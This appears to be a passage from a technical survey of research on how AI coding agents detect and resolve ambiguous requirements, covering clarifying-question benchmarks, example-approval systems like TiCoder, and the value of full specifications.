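A model can also look for a gap in the request and ask about it. Ma and colleagues tested this in their study of research methods, using 163 gaps that people had run into while implementing published work, each with a documented resolution. A clarification counted as successful if it addressed the gap, asked for enough information to resolve it and made no unsupported assumptions.

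GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the 13 models, scored 13.6% with only the description and 80.6% when the researchers told it what the gap was. It could usually write a good question but rarely identified what to ask about. When it only had to describe the gap, without classifying or resolving it, it found the right one 40.5% of the time. Generating a longer list of candidate gaps made the right one more likely to appear, but the model didn't choose it any more often, which is a reason to show the list to a person.

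The model was also poor at judging whether it needed to ask. It accepted 31% of the unclear descriptions as ready to implement and rejected 34% of the clear ones.

Finding the gap can greatly improve the result. On 20 smaller tasks, 70% of the programs written without the missing detail ran successfully, but only 30% implemented the intended method. With the detail supplied, 95% ran and 90% implemented it. These latter programs were written with the correct answer to a well-chosen question, so the gain is an upper limit on what a model could achieve by asking its own questions.

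The user answers only the questions that the model chooses to ask. Asking corrects a shared misreading if the model notices that it has chosen one interpretation over another. It may never ask about a default it takes for granted, such as sorting in ascending order.

### Results by type of ambiguity

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, measured which kinds of gap models ask about. They made 419 unclear tasks by deleting one to three pieces of information from LiveCodeBench problems, and wrote the question that would recover each piece. In each round, a model could ask one question or return its code. If the question matched one of theirs, the model received the deleted information. Five of the ten types of gap show how widely the results varied:

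| Missing information | Example of the question needed | How often models asked it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the program print? | 100% for three of five models |
| Units | Should the result be in seconds or minutes? | 66.7% for the same three models |
| Collection rules | What makes an element active? | At most 16.7% |
| Comparison rules | How should the program break a tie? | At most 12.5% |
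| Order of operations | Do the updates happen one by one or all at once? | 0% for three of five models |

Models asked more often about details that appear in the printed output than about rules inside the procedure. The identical scores suggest that some types had only a few examples, so the exact percentages mean little.

The tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before responding lowered its average to 0.24. The best model asked the right question about 30% of the time when the task had one gap, and the best model found both gaps 8% of the time when there were two.

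Some of this silence may have been justified. In one published example, Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards always contains at least one card. According to the remaining text, the stack starts with 100 cards and there are at most 100 operations, each removing no more than one card. The deleted sentence follows from this, so a careful reader would have nothing to ask. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the text and is therefore an ordinary error rather than a response to ambiguity.

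Models did much better in Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, where the gaps were more obvious. GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 tasks in three ways. It removed the goal, so that a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to "process" the list. It removed constraints, such as the requirement that a palindrome be the shortest possible. Or it replaced precise terms with vague ones, such as "organize" for "sort". A scripted user then answered the agents' questions. The table shows the share of missing details that agents had recovered by the end of the conversation:

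| Agent | Missing goal | Missing constraints | Vague terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.4% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 in the Codex harness | 72.9% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 in the Aider harness | 39.3% | 38.9% | 40.5% |

These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that vague terms are the hardest type. Only Claude Opus 4.1 did clearly worse on them, and the other four did slightly better. Their other evidence is that GPT-4o, writing code without asking questions, passed 11 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (6.7%) with vague terms, 16 (9.8%) with missing goals and 17 (10.4%) with missing constraints, a difference of at most six tasks. The harness mattered far more, since GPT-5 recovered nearly twice as many details in Codex as in Aider.

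The gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from how noticeable the omissions are. A request to "process" a list clearly leaves out what to do with it, whereas a missing tie-break rule is easy to overlook. Shared misreadings usually resemble the second case, because the request looks complete. *ClarEval*'s high scores are therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent would question the phrase "the maximum value".

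Both benchmarks gave the agents only unclear tasks to ask about, so neither shows how often they would ask needless questions.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Ambig-SWE*, by Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues, measured both kinds of mistake. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the technical detail. Each agent then received either the full issue or the short one, under one of three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the short issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Under the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full issues, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

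In a separate experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. With the short issues, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full ones. It typically read the code first and asked only what it couldn't find there, averaging about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder averaged about six questions but gained only slightly more information. The simulated user who answered the questions had the complete issue and knew which files needed changing, so a real user would probably be less helpful.

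Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, examined when asking a question is worthwhile during long tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On 100 tasks that required various software tools, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78% and GPT-5.2's from 42% to 74%. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.5.

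On software repairs without questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% and GPT-5.2 scored 69%. When the models could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew about the user. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions added less than half as many points per question as the first 124.

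A simple rule for deciding is to ask when

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, r is the chance that the question will correct it, L is the cost of delivering the wrong program, and c is the cost of the interruption. If a wrong program wastes an hour, a question takes five minutes and r is 80%, asking pays off when p is above about 10%. A shared misreading makes p hard to estimate, because matching programs can make it look close to zero.

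Pu and colleagues' tasks leave out some of the cases where asking a question matters most. They discarded a task if every run reached the same unintended result and a model judged that result a valid response to the shortened request. In their example, a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, so every agent would return all users and none would have an obvious reason to ask. The filter makes sense for a benchmark about noticing missing information, but a user who forgot to mention the age range would still get the wrong list.

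*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success in software tasks, then trains a model to ask about those. Ma and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies of question-asking, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Newer models exist, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so current agents may notice more gaps than these results suggest.

### Approving and rejecting examples

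People often find it easier to judge a specific result than to answer a general question about requirements. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, built a system called TiCoder around this idea. A later version, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), works as follows:

1. A model writes several programs and several tests from the request.
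2. The system runs the programs on the tests and picks one test to show the user.
3. The user says whether the proposed output is right, wrong or undefined. "Undefined" means that the input breaks an assumption of the task.
4. The system removes the programs that conflict with the answer and ranks the rest.

As an example, *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The request doesn't say what to do with repeated values, which leaves at least three readings:

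| Input lists | Each shared value once | Every copy in the first list | As many copies as both lists contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [2, 2, 2, 3] and [2, 2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 2, 3] | [2, 2, 3] |

Suppose a model writes ten programs. Six return each value once, three keep every copy from the first list, and one keeps as many copies as both lists contain. The user wants the last of these, perhaps to match items in two inventories. The system shows the user the lists in the bottom row with the most common output, [2, 3]. The user rejects it, which removes the six programs that a majority vote would have favored. The system then proposes [2, 2, 2, 3], and the user rejects that too, which removes three more programs and leaves the correct one.

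If the user had also supplied the right output, [2, 2, 3], the first answer would have removed nine programs. The 2024 version of TiCoder lets users supply the output, which takes more effort but also works when no candidate program is right.

With OpenAI's early Codex model, Lahiri and colleagues found that one to five simulated answers raised first-attempt success by 22 to 38 percentage points on MBPP and by 25 to 54 points on HumanEval. *Intent Formalization* reports that 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can use such examples to catch errors they would otherwise miss.

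An example can expose a misreading even when all the programs agree. If a system shows that the result for [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] is 12.5, a user who wanted an integer can reject it. This may rule out every program, but that is better than keeping ten wrong ones. Such an input is hard to find, though. TiCoder favours inputs on which the programs differ, and these programs give the same output on every input.

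### When the examples don't help

*Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks* (Nandan and Kumar, 2025) presents a system that generates examples without comparing several programs. It writes one program, uses the description to produce inputs that might be ambiguous, and shows the program's outputs. The user accepts or corrects each output, and the model then revises the program. The system is meant for programming students, but none took part in the evaluation. Nandan and Kumar chose the intended reading of each of six introductory tasks in advance and checked whether the system arrived at it.

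One task asked for the first vowel in a piece of text and gave "apple" as an example, with the answer "a". The intended reading was the vowel that comes first in the alphabet, though the more natural reading is the one that appears first in the text. Both readings give "a" for "apple". To separate them, the system needed a word such as "robe", where the intended reading gives "e" and the more natural one gives "o". A user shown only "hello" would approve the output under either reading, because both give "e".

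The system's inputs separated these two readings in only 12 of 100 runs. The system never produced the intended program, and 95 of the 100 final programs returned the vowel that comes first in the text. Its inputs still ruled out 94% of the wrong readings on average, because they easily eliminated 14 less likely ones, but that average means little if the remaining wrong reading is the one the model is most likely to implement.

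Feedback can also fail when the example exposes the mistake. Another task asked for the number of digits in an integer, and the intended program had to count each distinct digit once. This count differed from the ordinary digit count on every input used, and the model received the corrected outputs. It still returned a program that counted every digit in all 25 runs. A system should therefore run the revised program on the user's corrections before accepting it.

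A wrong approval does more damage than an uninformative example. In the shared-elements task, suppose the user glances at the bottom row and approves [2, 3]. The system then removes the only correct program and keeps the six that return each value once. *Intent Formalization* notes that approved tests stay in use to check later versions, so this test would also reject a later fix. Someone who answers 5% of such questions wrongly has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in five questions. Ranking rejected programs lower instead of deleting them would make a mistake easier to undo.

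### Restoring the specification

An agent can know that two programs conflict without knowing which one the user wants. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much a full specification and an automatic report of conflicts each help agents combine code. Two agents each wrote half the methods of a Python class from little more than the methods' names and inputs. He told one to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, so that their halves would often be incompatible. A third agent then tried to combine the halves, with or without the specification and the report.

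| What the third agent received | Average share of tests passed, 53 tasks |
|---|---|
| Method signatures only | 52.7% |
| Signatures and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

Restoring the full specification raised the pass rate by 36.2 percentage points. Adding the conflict report to the signatures did not improve the pass rate, and adding it to the full specification lowered the rate by 6.6 points. Chacón Sartori suggests that the report led the agent to favour small local fixes.

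The result with the full specification is almost identical to the 88.3% that a single agent achieved by writing the whole class. The third agent may therefore have largely rewritten the code instead of reconciling the two halves, but it needed the missing requirements in either case.

Because the agents had opposite instructions, the experiment tests recovery from a known conflict rather than a shared misreading. Agents that share a misreading would produce compatible halves, so the report would have no conflicts to list. The experiment also had a complete specification to restore, but a user who has written one vague sentence may have nothing else written down.

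### Comparing outside sources of intent

No study compares the main outside sources of intent on the same tasks, but their costs and limits differ in predictable ways:

| Source | Cost | Shared misreadings it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the user approves | A few short judgements for each request | Those that give a wrong output on an example shown | The examples may miss the difference, or the user may approve a wrong output |
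| Independently written tests | Someone has to work out inputs and expected results | Those the test writer doesn't share | A writer who has only the description can misread it too |
| Domain rules | An expert writes each rule, and a tool checks it on many inputs | Those that break a rule | Many wrong programs obey the rules |
| An existing reference system | Little for each new input, once the system is running | Those that change the output on a tested input | The old system's behaviour may not be what the user wants now |

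For a small, one-off request, examples that the user approves are probably the best start, because the user can supply the missing intent directly in a minute or two. Independent tests make more sense for important code. Separating the tester from the coder prevents copying, but the tester also needs information that the coder lacked to correct a shared misreading, for example from a conversation with the user.

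Domain rules cover more cases than examples because they apply to every input. A rule that the result must be an integer from the list would expose the misreading of "the maximum value" as soon as a program returned 12.5. The same rule would accept a program that always returned the smallest integer in the list, so it can't replace tests with exact results. Someone also has to know that the result should be an integer, which is the detail the request left out.

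Existing documents and code can supply such details without interrupting anyone, though agents don't always find them. In a small trial by Ma and colleagues, a model searched the materials published with a research paper for details already identified as missing. It found a supported answer in five of 20 selected cases.

A running reference system can show the expected output for any number of specific inputs, which makes it especially useful when a new program has to replace an old one. But someone still has to think of the right inputs. *Probing the Unknown* (2025) studies this skill in a large programming course, where students receive incomplete tasks and can submit inputs to see what the intended program returns. In an earlier contest it describes, 67 undergraduates did the same and found some of the missing details, but often overlooked subtle ones such as how to break ties, which the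 models in *ClarifyCodeBench* also rarely asked about.
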